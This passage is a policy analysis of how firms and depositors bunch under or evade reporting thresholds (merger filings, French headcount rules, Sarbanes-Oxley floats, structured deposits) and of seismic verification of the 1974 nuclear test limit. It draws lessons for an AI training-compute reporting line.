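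Published prices may also understate the problem, since merging parties do not have to disclose them. Of more than 123,000 US mergers that Wollmann examined for 1994 to 2011, 59.7 per cent had no disclosed value. Deals without a published price grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to the others after the 2001 amendment, and mergers between competitors account for a disproportionate part of the growth. Many researchers had assumed that these deals were simply too minor for anyone to bother publishing a price. Antitrust lawyers warn clients that an announcement can alert the agencies to an exempt deal.

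For some of these deals, Wollmann could work out the price from the buyer's accounts. If a listed company spent $40 million on acquisitions in a year and made only one, that deal cost $40 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between about $10 million and $100 million, so the original Act would have covered most of these deals, but the amended Act did not. Raising the reporting threshold therefore seems to have reduced what both the public and the agencies learned about mergers.

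### Do the extra mergers do harm?

Stapp accepts that the 2001 amendment led to more small mergers but disputes that these mergers were bad. Firms might have bought more small companies simply because it had become cheaper and less risky, or because they feared that an agency would block a harmless deal. Wollmann conceded in 2019 that his results did not settle which policy was better, since a higher notification threshold also relieves firms of paperwork and frees the agencies to work on other cases.

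Stapp's second objection is that Wollmann defined competitors too broadly, as any two firms with the same four-digit code in the standard official industry classification. These categories are usually much broader than real markets. For example, two pest-control firms at opposite ends of the country share a code even though they have no customers in common. Stapp cites a sample of 80 price-fixing indictments, in 52 of which the industry category was at least 100 times larger than the affected market. He adds that blocked mergers are so rare that the data can hardly show whether enforcement, as opposed to investigation, changed.

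Wollmann's later study of dialysis, accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, largely answers these points for one industry. Patients with kidney failure need treatment several times a week and choose a clinic nearby, which makes it possible to define markets realistically and calculate shares from patient numbers. The government sets most of the prices, so clinics compete for patients through the quality of care, which can be measured from records of deaths and hospital stays. The data cover about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, only about half of which were reportable. The FTC stopped around 300 by making the buyers give up clinics.

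Wollmann measured how much each purchase would reduce competition by the rise in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If two of ten equal firms merge, it rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If an area's only two clinics merge and each has half the patients, it rises by 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000. Among reportable purchases, the share that the FTC made buyers undo rose steeply with the increase in the index, approaching 90 per cent for the largest increases. Among exempt purchases, that share stayed close to zero, even where the deal created a local monopoly. Wollmann estimates that, all else equal, exemption cuts the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 per cent.

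He then tracked patients' outcomes, which were stable before the exempt purchases that most reduced competition. Soon afterwards, the survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 per cent, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from a base of 64 per cent. These changes are relative to exempt purchases that barely affected competition and to reportable purchases, so a general decline in care after takeovers would not explain them. This is direct evidence of harm, which the 2019 study lacked.

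Wollmann also built a model of how patients choose clinics, how clinics choose quality and how much work each case creates for the FTC. He used it to estimate what would have happened if every dialysis merger had been reportable. The benefits, mostly years of life valued in dollars, came to about $2.1 billion and the costs to about $10 million. The costs are low partly because firms would not have proposed many of the harmful deals. The benefit figure assumes that the FTC would have treated small deals as it treated large ones. The cost figure covers only the government's costs, not what firms would have spent on filings. With about 2,000 exempt ownership changes, firms' costs would have to exceed $1 million per clinic to outweigh the benefits.

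It is uncertain how far this extends beyond dialysis. Few industries have markets as narrow, and Wollmann only infers that fuller notice would be worthwhile in many of them. Other evidence also suggests harm. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its rivals should suffer, but Kepler and his co-authors found that rivals' share prices rose more when a deal just under the threshold joined direct competitors, and that retail prices rose after such deals. Aggarwal and Baxamusa compared listed companies just above and just below the threshold, and found that the combined firms and their competitors cut research spending, patenting and investment by more after the unreported mergers. Stapp is right that a count of small mergers does not prove harm, but later researchers have studied outcomes directly and found harm.

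Most of the dialysis deals were far below the filing line. A single clinic might be worth $3 million to $5 million, and for most of the period a company could buy a chain of a dozen without a filing. Buyers had no need to trim the price or rewrite the contract, so a bunching estimate would not have detected these deals. The harm arose because Congress used size as a proxy for danger, but a small deal can eliminate all the competition in a small market. An AI reporting line would have a similar weakness if a run far below it could produce a dangerous model, and a search for runs clustered just under the line would not reveal that weakness.

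Some legislatures have responded with lower or more targeted thresholds. Several US states now require notice of healthcare deals. Washington State, followed by California and Colorado, has adopted broader notification rules. Australia made merger notification compulsory in 2026.

### Rule 801.90 and the Nvidia-Groq deal

Under the FTC's Rule 801.90, if the parties use a transaction or other device for the purpose of avoiding a filing, the agencies disregard the device and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) argues that a price just below the threshold does not break the rule, even if the parties chose it expressly to avoid filing, because in substance they have bought something worth less than the threshold. On this reading, many of the deals that Kepler and his co-authors found just below the threshold are legal.

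Earnouts and other side benefits are less straightforward, because part of what the buyer pays may not count toward the value that determines whether a deal must be reported. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions and learned of more than 1,000 unreported ones. Wollmann notes that many would have been reportable if the thresholds had included debt, deferred pay and milestone payments to sellers.

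The agencies have rarely enforced the rule, and against fairly blatant schemes. In 1987 the British builder Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical company, when the threshold was $15 million. A partnership it had formed with two financial institutions bought more. Because no partner controlled the partnership, it did not meet the Act's size test. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares under options agreed in advance. The government sued in 1992, and Beazer paid $760,000.

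In March 2016 Toshiba needed cash before its financial year ended, sooner than the agencies could clear the sale of its medical business to Canon. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on the business and one non-voting share, while a shell company held the voting shares. Canon filed afterwards and exercised the options in December. Each company paid a $2.5 million penalty in 2019. The FTC's staff then explained that they ask whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy was legitimate, but it could get the money in time only by delaying the filing, so the structure broke the rule.

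The current dispute is about a deal that avoided notice despite being priced far above the threshold. On 24 December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models, and to hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive. Early reports put the price at $20 billion, about 150 times the current threshold, but Reuters has since reported $17 billion. Groq remained legally independent and kept the right to license its designs to others. The companies did not file because the FTC office that administers the Act has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and hiring people is not an acquisition.

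In March 2026 Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, that the company had acquired Groq "in all but name". They asked whether it had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, which employees it had hired and who would own the chip designs. They also quoted Rule 801.90 but replaced its reference to the Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule sound broader than it is. The rule can be used to show that a company should have filed, but a finding that the deal unlawfully reduced competition would require a separate case.

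HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not apply to such deals without more evidence, because nobody acted as a secret agent for Nvidia, the structure did not change after a clearance, and no series of steps would have needed a filing if carried out at once. The firm allows that the answer could differ if a licence were exclusive in practice, for example because the licensor dissolved. The senators would reply that Groq is a much weaker competitor without its founder and engineers, whatever its licence permits. Under the FTC staff's test, the outcome may depend on whether Nvidia had a reason for the structure other than avoiding a filing. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, from The Next Web, suggests that avoidance will be hard to prove because merger law generally focuses on whether control of a company has changed hands.

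The Justice Department opened an investigation shortly after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to people quoted in *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* in The Indian Express. These people expected a fine at most and thought Nvidia was unlikely to have to undo the deal. In October 2026, Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers* cited a Reuters report that the department was also asking whether Nvidia had favoured customers who bought Groq processors when it allocated its scarce AI chips. The investigation has no outcome yet, and the department may find no wrongdoing.

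Compute thresholds face both problems. A developer could shrink a training run to just under the threshold or divide it into parts, which calls for a rule on splitting. It could also obtain the same capability through an activity that the rules do not classify as training, which would be harder to detect by looking for runs of suspicious size.

### The fight over what a filing must contain

The agencies have also tried to get more information from each filing. In October 2024 the FTC unanimously adopted a much longer form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. It required parties to explain the reasons for the deal in writing, describe overlaps in their products and supply chains, list their top customers and give details of certain minority investors. Under the old form, the agencies requested this kind of material only where a filing raised concerns, according to Steptoe's *Update On New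 HSR Rule* (2025).

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form. The Act lets the FTC make rules that are "necessary and appropriate", which the court read to mean that a form's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs. The government estimated that the new form would take 239,020 extra hours and cost $139.3 million. According to FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026), the judge found no evidence that gaps in the old form had let through illegal mergers that the new one would catch.

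Wollmann's research, which the FTC cited in support of its changes, shows what happens when the agencies are not told about a deal, but it offers little evidence on whether they need longer filings for deals they already know about. Wollmann favours a simpler form than the current one for small deals. An AI inspectorate with a low reporting threshold would face a similar choice between a short declaration from many developers and a long one from few.

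In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and the old form came back into use at once. The FTC still accepts the longer form from anyone who chooses to file it. It has said it may write a new rule whatever happens in court, and it took public comments until 26 May. Baker Botts' *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the case that day until 31 December 2026, at the agencies' request.

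## Firms that stay just below a size threshold

Merging companies can often bring a price below a filing threshold by rewriting a contract. Regulators also set thresholds for numbers of employees, the value of a company's shares and amounts of cash. A firm with 49 employees that wants to hire another can respond to a threshold of 50 in three ways. It can stay at 49, hire the extra person but still report 49, or put new staff in a second company. Each response can leave a cluster of cases just below the threshold, which researchers measure with bunching methods, as they do for mergers. Researchers cannot tell the three responses apart from a count of cases alone, and the responses have very different consequences for the rule.

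### French companies at 50 employees

Between 2000 and 2015, French labour law required companies that reached 50 employees to organise elections for a works council, a body of staff representatives with paid time for its work and a budget of 0.2 per cent of payroll. These companies also had to set up a health and safety committee and a scheme that paid staff a share of profits when the return on equity passed 5 per cent.

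In company tax returns, the number of firms peaks at 48 and 49 employees, then drops at 50 and stays lower. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this pattern in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* to estimate what the duties cost the economy. In their model, more talented managers run larger firms, and the duties act as a tax on labour at firms with 50 or more employees. Some firms stay at 49 to avoid the tax, while larger firms pay it and hire fewer people than they otherwise would. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Supporters of a 2019 law that softened the thresholds cited this work.

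These estimates depend on a headcount that each employer reports on its own tax return. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt the same figure from social security records, where employers declare the dates, pay and hours of every employee. The peak at 49 disappeared, and the number of firms declined fairly smoothly through 50.

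Random errors in the social security records could also have this effect, by spreading a real peak over neighbouring sizes. Askenazy and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate understatement. Away from the threshold, about half of firms declared fewer employees than the records showed, often by only one or two. Near 50 employees, the share rose to about 70 per cent. The share of firms that understated by exactly one jumped at a recorded size of 50, the share that understated by exactly two jumped at 51, and so on, so each jump occurred where the declared size was 49. Smaller jumps appeared even among firms with more than 70 employees. Random errors should also have produced a spike of firms with a recorded size of 48 that overstated by one, but there was none.

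Firms risk little by understating their headcount to the tax authority. The authority generally does not use headcount to calculate tax and so does not check the number, and a false figure usually carries no fine. Social security records are harder to falsify because workers' pensions and benefits depend on them, and thousands of inspectors look for undeclared work.

Labour law based the main duties on full-time equivalents, not the tax headcount. Calculating full-time equivalents meant adding up part-timers' contracted hours, and outside unions could not see the contracts. The tax headcount became public through the commercial courts. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent once the declared tax headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the full-time equivalent recorded in social security data reached 50. More than half of the firms with about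 70 full-time equivalents had sent the government no election report.

Workers who challenged an employer's count could spend years in court over fractions of a person. In one case, a company had refused to share its profits for 2005 on the ground that it was too small. A works council formed later hired an auditor, the employer hired another, and they disagreed about the months that mattered:

| Month | Count by the works council's auditor | Count by the employer's auditor |
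|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | 50.31 | 49.98 |
| January 2005 | 50.00 | 49.67 |
| March 2005 | 50.14 | 49.33 |

Workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the higher counts in 2017, twelve years after the profits in question.

The French evidence therefore points mainly to misreporting, which makes the estimate of 3.4 per cent of GDP look too high. Firms that understated their size had grown much faster beforehand than firms that did not, but only about as fast afterwards, so the comparison does not prove that the threshold left growth unaffected. Askenazy and colleagues also found that recorded headcounts changed slightly less from year to year just below 50, which suggests that some firms held back from growing.

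The duties also cost firms a significant amount. Firms that declared 50 or more employees made about €1,100 less profit per employee than those that declared 40 to 49, or about €55,000 a year at a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. Their total includes €29,000 for the council's budget, which seems to be a mistake, since 0.2 per cent of the payroll for 50 people at €20 an hour is about €3,000. With that figure, the two duties explain about €30,000. Much of the money went to the staff, and that part was a transfer rather than a loss to the economy.

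### American companies at $75 million

After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its most expensive provision, section 404(b), requires companies to pay an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, applied the rule only to companies with a public float of at least $75 million. Public float is the market value of shares not held by directors, managers or very large shareholders. Companies above the threshold also had to file their annual reports sooner.

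Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015. After the rule came in, there were 151 more yearly reports with a float between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 predicted by a smooth curve. This excess of about 13 per cent was a third of the excess that other researchers found just under the merger threshold. There was no detectable excess before 2003, when companies had no reason to stay under $75 million, and hardly any after 2009.

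Some companies near the $75 million threshold had nothing to gain by staying below it. Once a company's float crosses the threshold, the extra duties apply until the float falls below $50 million, so Dharmapala excluded 1,508 reports by companies that had probably already crossed. Until 2007, companies above the threshold could also use a simpler form to sell new shares, which gave a few of them a reason to stay above it.

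Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, also found bunching at $75 million between 2003 and 2007, but none in earlier years or at three other values where no rule began. Companies just below the line had more debt and paid more to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when companies measure their float under SEC rules, but not in the third. Their investment and operations did not change. These companies mostly did reduce their floats, although some may have done so only briefly.

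Companies could also adjust how they counted their float. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Feng Gao that compared reported floats with estimates from ownership data. Companies that expected high audit costs classified more shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered the reported float without any change in ownership. Companies have some discretion over who counts as an insider. They often exclude shareholders with 10 per cent or more from the float, but some exclude those with 5 per cent.

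The two bunching studies disagree about how much companies reduced their floats. Ewens and colleagues estimate that a company with a natural float of $95 million would just find it worthwhile to reduce it to $75 million, while Dharmapala estimates a reduction of at most $1.2 million. The difference is probably partly because Ewens and colleagues look only at the years when bunching was strongest, and at companies that had been below the line the year before. They also allow for companies that overshoot or cannot adjust. They infer from the size of the reduction that compliance cost such a company about $122,000 a year, net of any benefit. In surveys, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of about $510,000, but companies that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate.

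### Splitting cash deposits

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The bank fills in the form, and the customer only has to provide identification. Investigators use the reports to trace untaxed income and the proceeds of crime. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same day belong to one person, it must add them together, but it does not have to add deposits from different days. Someone with $36,000 could therefore deposit $9,000 on each of four days without triggering a report.

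Each of these deposits is real, and the bank records it correctly, but investigators never receive a report of the $36,000. Congress therefore made it a crime in 1986 to split up a transaction in order to evade the report, an offence known as structuring. The law applies even if the money is lawful, and the basic maximum sentence is five years in prison.

After a casino told a gambler who owed it $160,000 that it would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew it was illegal to split transactions to avoid reporting. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still show that the person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

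Banks keep deposit records private, so there is no public data for calculating bunching below $10,000. Investigators instead look for repeated deposits just under that amount in one person's account. Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including suspected structuring, so a series of $9,000 deposits can attract more attention than a single large one.

A series of small deposits is weak evidence of a person's purpose, though. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from the account of Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer. His insurance covered cash in the shop only up to $10,000, so he had good reason to bank small sums often. That year the IRS also seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a Mexican restaurant in Iowa. She had deliberately kept her deposits below $10,000, but only because her mother had told her it would save the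 bank paperwork. The IRS used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without charging its owner with a crime. Dehko and Hinders eventually got their money back.

In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of 278 structuring forfeitures and found that in 91 per cent of them the money came from lawful sources. Some of the owners had probably broken the law by deliberately avoiding the report, but most had no underlying crime to hide. The IRS had announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing lawful money for structuring. A 2019 law now limits its structuring seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone split up to conceal another crime, though structuring itself remains an offence.

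Congress could have reduced the need to prove a purpose by making banks add up deposits over a week or a month. That would have caught the four $9,000 deposits, but it would also have required reports on many more ordinary shops.

### Which responses defeat the rule

A company that really stays smaller may not defeat the rule. If a listed company replaces shares with debt, outside shareholders have less money in it for the audit rule to protect. A French firm that really stops at 49 employees does not deprive anyone of a works council that the law promised them, although it may leave a job unfilled. This argument is weaker if the reduction is temporary. A company that lowers its share price for one day in June may have just as much outside shareholders' money at stake in July.

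Misstating size defeats the rule. If a French firm with 60 employees declares 49, its staff lose the council and profit share they are entitled to, and the government cannot see that anything is missing. Splitting also defeats the rule if the authority considers each part separately. For companies, French courts can address this by treating legally separate firms under common management as a single unit for staff representation.

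Regulators should be careful about inferring compliance from a lack of bunching. The size distribution of French firms in the social security records is smooth, yet many firms well above 50 employees ignored their duties. Askenazy and colleagues found the evasion only by comparing the tax returns with another source.

### What determines the size of the cluster

Firms have more reason to stay below a threshold when the duty it triggers is heavier. American companies bunched just below $75 million when section 404 was new and expensive, and regulators tried to reduce its cost in 2007. Bunching had virtually disappeared by 2010, which is consistent with a lighter burden but does not prove it. Dharmapala warns that little bunching can mean either that a duty is cheap to comply with or that the measured quantity is hard to control.

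Tight clusters can form below a threshold when people control the measured number precisely. A depositor can choose to deposit exactly $9,900, and an employer can report 49 workers, but a company cannot fix its share price on a particular day. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* describes changes proposed in May 2026 that would make control even harder. The SEC would average the float over ten business days instead of using one day's value, and would change a company's status only after two consecutive years past the threshold. The proposal would also raise the threshold for the full set of duties to $2 billion, which would free most companies near $75 million from the audit requirement.

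How easily a firm's size can be checked affects how many firms cluster just below a threshold and how they avoid it. French employers understated their headcount in records that nobody checked, but the records that inspectors used show little sign of understatement.

All three factors suggest that many developers would train just under an AI reporting line of 10^22 FLOP if crossing it were burdensome. The approval that the draft treaty requires above that line is a much heavier burden than a bank's form. A developer controls its compute almost as precisely as a depositor controls cash, because it chooses the chips and the duration and can stop a run at a planned total. Compute is harder to check than cash, because an estimate with an error factor of 2 could not reliably separate a run of 1.2 × 10^22 from one of 9 × 10^21. A developer that really stopped at 9 × 10^21 would do little harm to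 the treaty, since its run would use less than a hundredth of the cap. The larger danger is that a developer trains a model to just under the line, starts a "new" run from the same parameters, and repeats this many times. Inspectors could add together all the runs that contribute to one model, as banks add together a day's deposits, without having to prove why the developer divided them. But they would need records that link each run to the one before it, which a developer below the reporting line would not have filed.

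## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the dispute over Soviet yields

The closest precedent for a disputed compute cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. That limit, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT, was more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Until 1988 neither government could put instruments beside the other's explosions, so each inferred yields from tremors recorded far away. By 1984 the American government was accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many American seismologists thought the same records were consistent with compliance.

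### A limit without a way to measure it

Negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks. According to a participant's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), they printed the final text with a blank for the limit, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev settled the number in Moscow. The Soviet defence and nuclear weapons ministries had wanted to allow larger tests. The author recalls, without being sure of the figures, a proposal for one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons) and three or four of 500 kilotons.

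The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) applied the limit from 31 March 1976. Each side was to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors. A separate treaty of 1976 set the same limit for single peaceful explosions, so that neither government could exceed it by labelling a weapon test a peaceful explosion.

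The original protocol would also have required the two governments to exchange geological data and carry out two calibration explosions in each geologically distinct testing area. These duties would begin only when both countries ratified the treaty. The US Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway, but the Senate never received the data that might have reassured it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by a research agency of Congress, adds that many experts would not have trusted the data, because the protocol gave outsiders no way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported.

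Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

### From ground motion to kilotons

It was easy to detect a 150-kiloton explosion and distinguish it from an earthquake. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, called estimating its yield "remarkably contentious".

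An underground explosion compresses the surrounding rock and sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior to seismometers thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists turn the recording into a magnitude:

magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + distance correction

Here A is the size of the largest swing in the first few seconds and T is the duration of one cycle. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times larger adds one unit. After averaging the results from many stations, seismologists relate magnitude to yield:

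magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

They find a and b from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and some French tests, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few of its explosions.

The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced P waves about twice as large as one of equal yield in Nevada, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

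This small difference in magnitude becomes a large error in kilotons. The US government kept its values of a and b secret, but suppose b is 0.75, which is close to the slope near 150 kilotons of a formula that the Office of Technology Assessment gives for another type of wave. An uncorrected bias of 0.35 would then multiply the estimated yield by 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9, so a lawful 150-kiloton explosion would appear to be about 440 kilotons. If analysts corrected for only 0.20 of the bias, the estimate would still be about 240 kilotons.

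Seismologists could estimate the bias without knowing any Soviet yields by comparing different kinds of wave from the same explosion. Surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the crust, largely avoid the hot rock deep beneath Nevada. Relative to these waves, P waves were weaker from Nevada than from Kazakhstan. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. An explosion can distort surface waves by releasing stress stored in the rock, but analysts could detect this and partly correct for it.

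During the decade before 1988, panels of seismologists repeatedly urged the US government to use a larger bias correction, and the government raised it several times. Outsiders could follow much of the argument. Evernden and Marsh (1987) noted in *Physics Today* that the government had declassified enough American yields to derive an accurate yield formula for Nevada.

### The accusation and its critics

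In January 1984, in a report reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984), President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the testing limit. He stated more definitely that it was violating several other treaties. The White House's *NSDD 161*, a directive on arms control compliance, reaffirmed the finding on nuclear tests but acknowledged ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet testing. The administration repeated the finding in December 1985 and in a March 1987 report (Reagan Library, 1987). Another White House directive, *NSDD 202*, described a military benefit only if Soviet yields had been substantially above 150 kilotons.

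Part of the case that the Soviet Union had broken the limit was that the largest explosions at Shagan River, within the Semipalatinsk site, had much higher P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The difference in geology would produce higher magnitudes even at equal yields, so the conclusion depended on the correction for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any such correction "at best an educated guess". But it argued that analysts can accurately compare tests in one area because they share the same bias, and that the pattern at Shagan River strongly suggested violations.

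Officials were concerned by a marked increase in the size of the largest Soviet explosions around 1978. If the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit in 1976 and 1977, the later tests must have broken it, but the increase cannot show that the earlier tests were at 150 kilotons. Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, suggested in a 1984 letter to *Science* that the Soviet Union might have moved its high-yield tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site. There had also been a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

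Some accounts alleged much larger breaches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* cited congressional sources who put a test on 14 September at about 700 kilotons. Satellite photographs showed measurement vans at about twice their usual distance from the explosion, and more ground damage than from earlier tests. The date matches a 1980 explosion that Sykes and his colleagues later estimated at 150 kilotons. The photographs suggest the test was unusually large for the site, but they do not give a yield. A missing bias correction could explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

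Sykes and his colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest Soviet explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986:

| Date | Yield from P waves alone (kilotons) | Yield with surface waves, where measured (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | not measured |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | not measured |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | not measured |
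| 27 October 1984 | 140 | not measured |

The P-wave estimates average 153 kilotons, or 150 if the surface-wave results replace them where available. The team chose a bias of 0.35 to make the P-wave results agree with those from surface waves, so the agreement between the columns is not an independent check. Sykes also sat on the advisory panel for the congressional study that published the figures.

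Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious motive to excuse the Soviet Union, reached a similar conclusion from its statistical studies. Milo Nordyke, the head of its treaty verification programme, told the Senate in February 1987 that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing some yield limit, and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. An unknown bias would shift all the magnitudes at a site together, so analysts could see a ceiling in the magnitudes before they knew how many kilotons it represented.

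With a smaller bias correction than Sykes's, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests, so treating the Soviet estimates as proof of cheating would imply that the United States had cheated too.

### Random errors and shared errors

The State Department put the uncertainty in its seismic yield estimates at a factor of 2, with 95 per cent confidence. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading because a 300-kiloton explosion would have less than a one in 40 chance of producing an estimate of 150 or less. The chance that two such explosions would both produce estimates that low was about one in 1,600,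 and for three it was about one in 64,000. A government that tested at 300 kilotons would also risk an estimate near 450.

A country that obeys the limit can still appear to break it. If it carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. The Office suggested concluding that a violation was likely only when an estimate reached about 180 to 190 kilotons, much as police allow some margin before ticketing a speeding driver.

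The odds of 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 64,000 assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. But the Office reported that most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons came from the bias, which is the same for every test at one site. If American analysts had overcorrected for it, all three estimates would have been too low. The odds were therefore too reassuring until someone calibrated the Soviet site. Soviet officials could have safely exploited the mistake, however, only if they knew the Americans were overcorrecting.

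Combining several types of wave reduces the random part of the error. At Nevada, P waves alone gave an error factor of 1.45, Lg waves 1.74, and seismic moment, a measure of the force at the source, 2.13. Since these errors were independent, analysts could weight and combine the three estimates, and the combined error factor F follows from:

1 ÷ (ln F)² = 1 ÷ (ln 1.45)² + 1 ÷ (ln 1.74)² + 1 ÷ (ln 2.13)²

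This gives F = 1.33. Most seismologists expected a factor of about 1.5 at the Soviet site with these methods, and 1.3 after calibration. The remaining difference was due to uncertainty in the bias, which averaging would not remove at an uncalibrated site.

Officials also came to demand more accuracy. In 1974 they had accepted a factor of 2 at 90 per cent confidence, a looser standard than the same factor at 95 per cent. By the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3. According to the Office, many people believed the administration had chosen that figure because it matched the claimed accuracy of an on-site system it favoured.

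### Measuring one explosion to correct the others

The on-site system was CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. Methods like this are called hydrodynamic because rock under such pressure behaves like a fluid.

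CORRTEX needs advance notice and foreign technicians at the site, and it can't detect secret tests. The administration wanted to use it for every test above 50 kilotons. The Office thought that a few CORRTEX measurements could calibrate the seismic method, after which seismometers would do nearly as well without visits. Calibration takes a few steps, shown here with invented figures:

- Measure an explosion at the Soviet site with a cable, and find a yield of 120 kilotons.
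- Average the P-wave magnitudes from stations around the world, and find 6.10.
- Look up the magnitude that the Nevada formula predicts for 120 kilotons, 5.75.
- Treat the difference, 0.35, as the bias, and subtract it from the magnitude of every explosion at that site.

A correction based on a single explosion can have a considerable error. If the cable measurement has an error factor of 1.3 and the P-wave measurement 1.45, and the errors are independent, the corrected formula could be off by a factor of about 1.6. With ten explosions, this falls to about 1.15. The correction also applies only where the rocks are similar, so a large or varied test site needs several corrections.

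Because a test site's geology hardly changes, calibration corrects yield estimates for past tests as well as new ones. The Office argued that the Soviet Union would never have offered to let Americans calibrate the site if it had been cheating there. The offer is some evidence against cheating, but not proof, because a government might accept embarrassment over past tests in return for a treaty it wanted.

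The first steps came from outside government in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that scientists from each country measure a test in the other country with both CORRTEX and seismic methods. Formal talks opened that November, and teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988.

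In August and September 1988 the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site using hydrodynamic methods. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) reports seismic measurements of the Soviet explosion from four stations between about 160 and 740 kilometres away. The average Lg magnitude was 5.97, which the Nevada formula converts to 118 kilotons. The Nevada formula is safer to apply to Lg waves than to P waves, but the Office had warned that even for Lg waves it would need some adjustment in Kazakhstan. Such corrections could apply to a long record of tests. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), for example, analysed every reported explosion at Shagan River from 1965 to 1988.

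### What the 1990 protocol required

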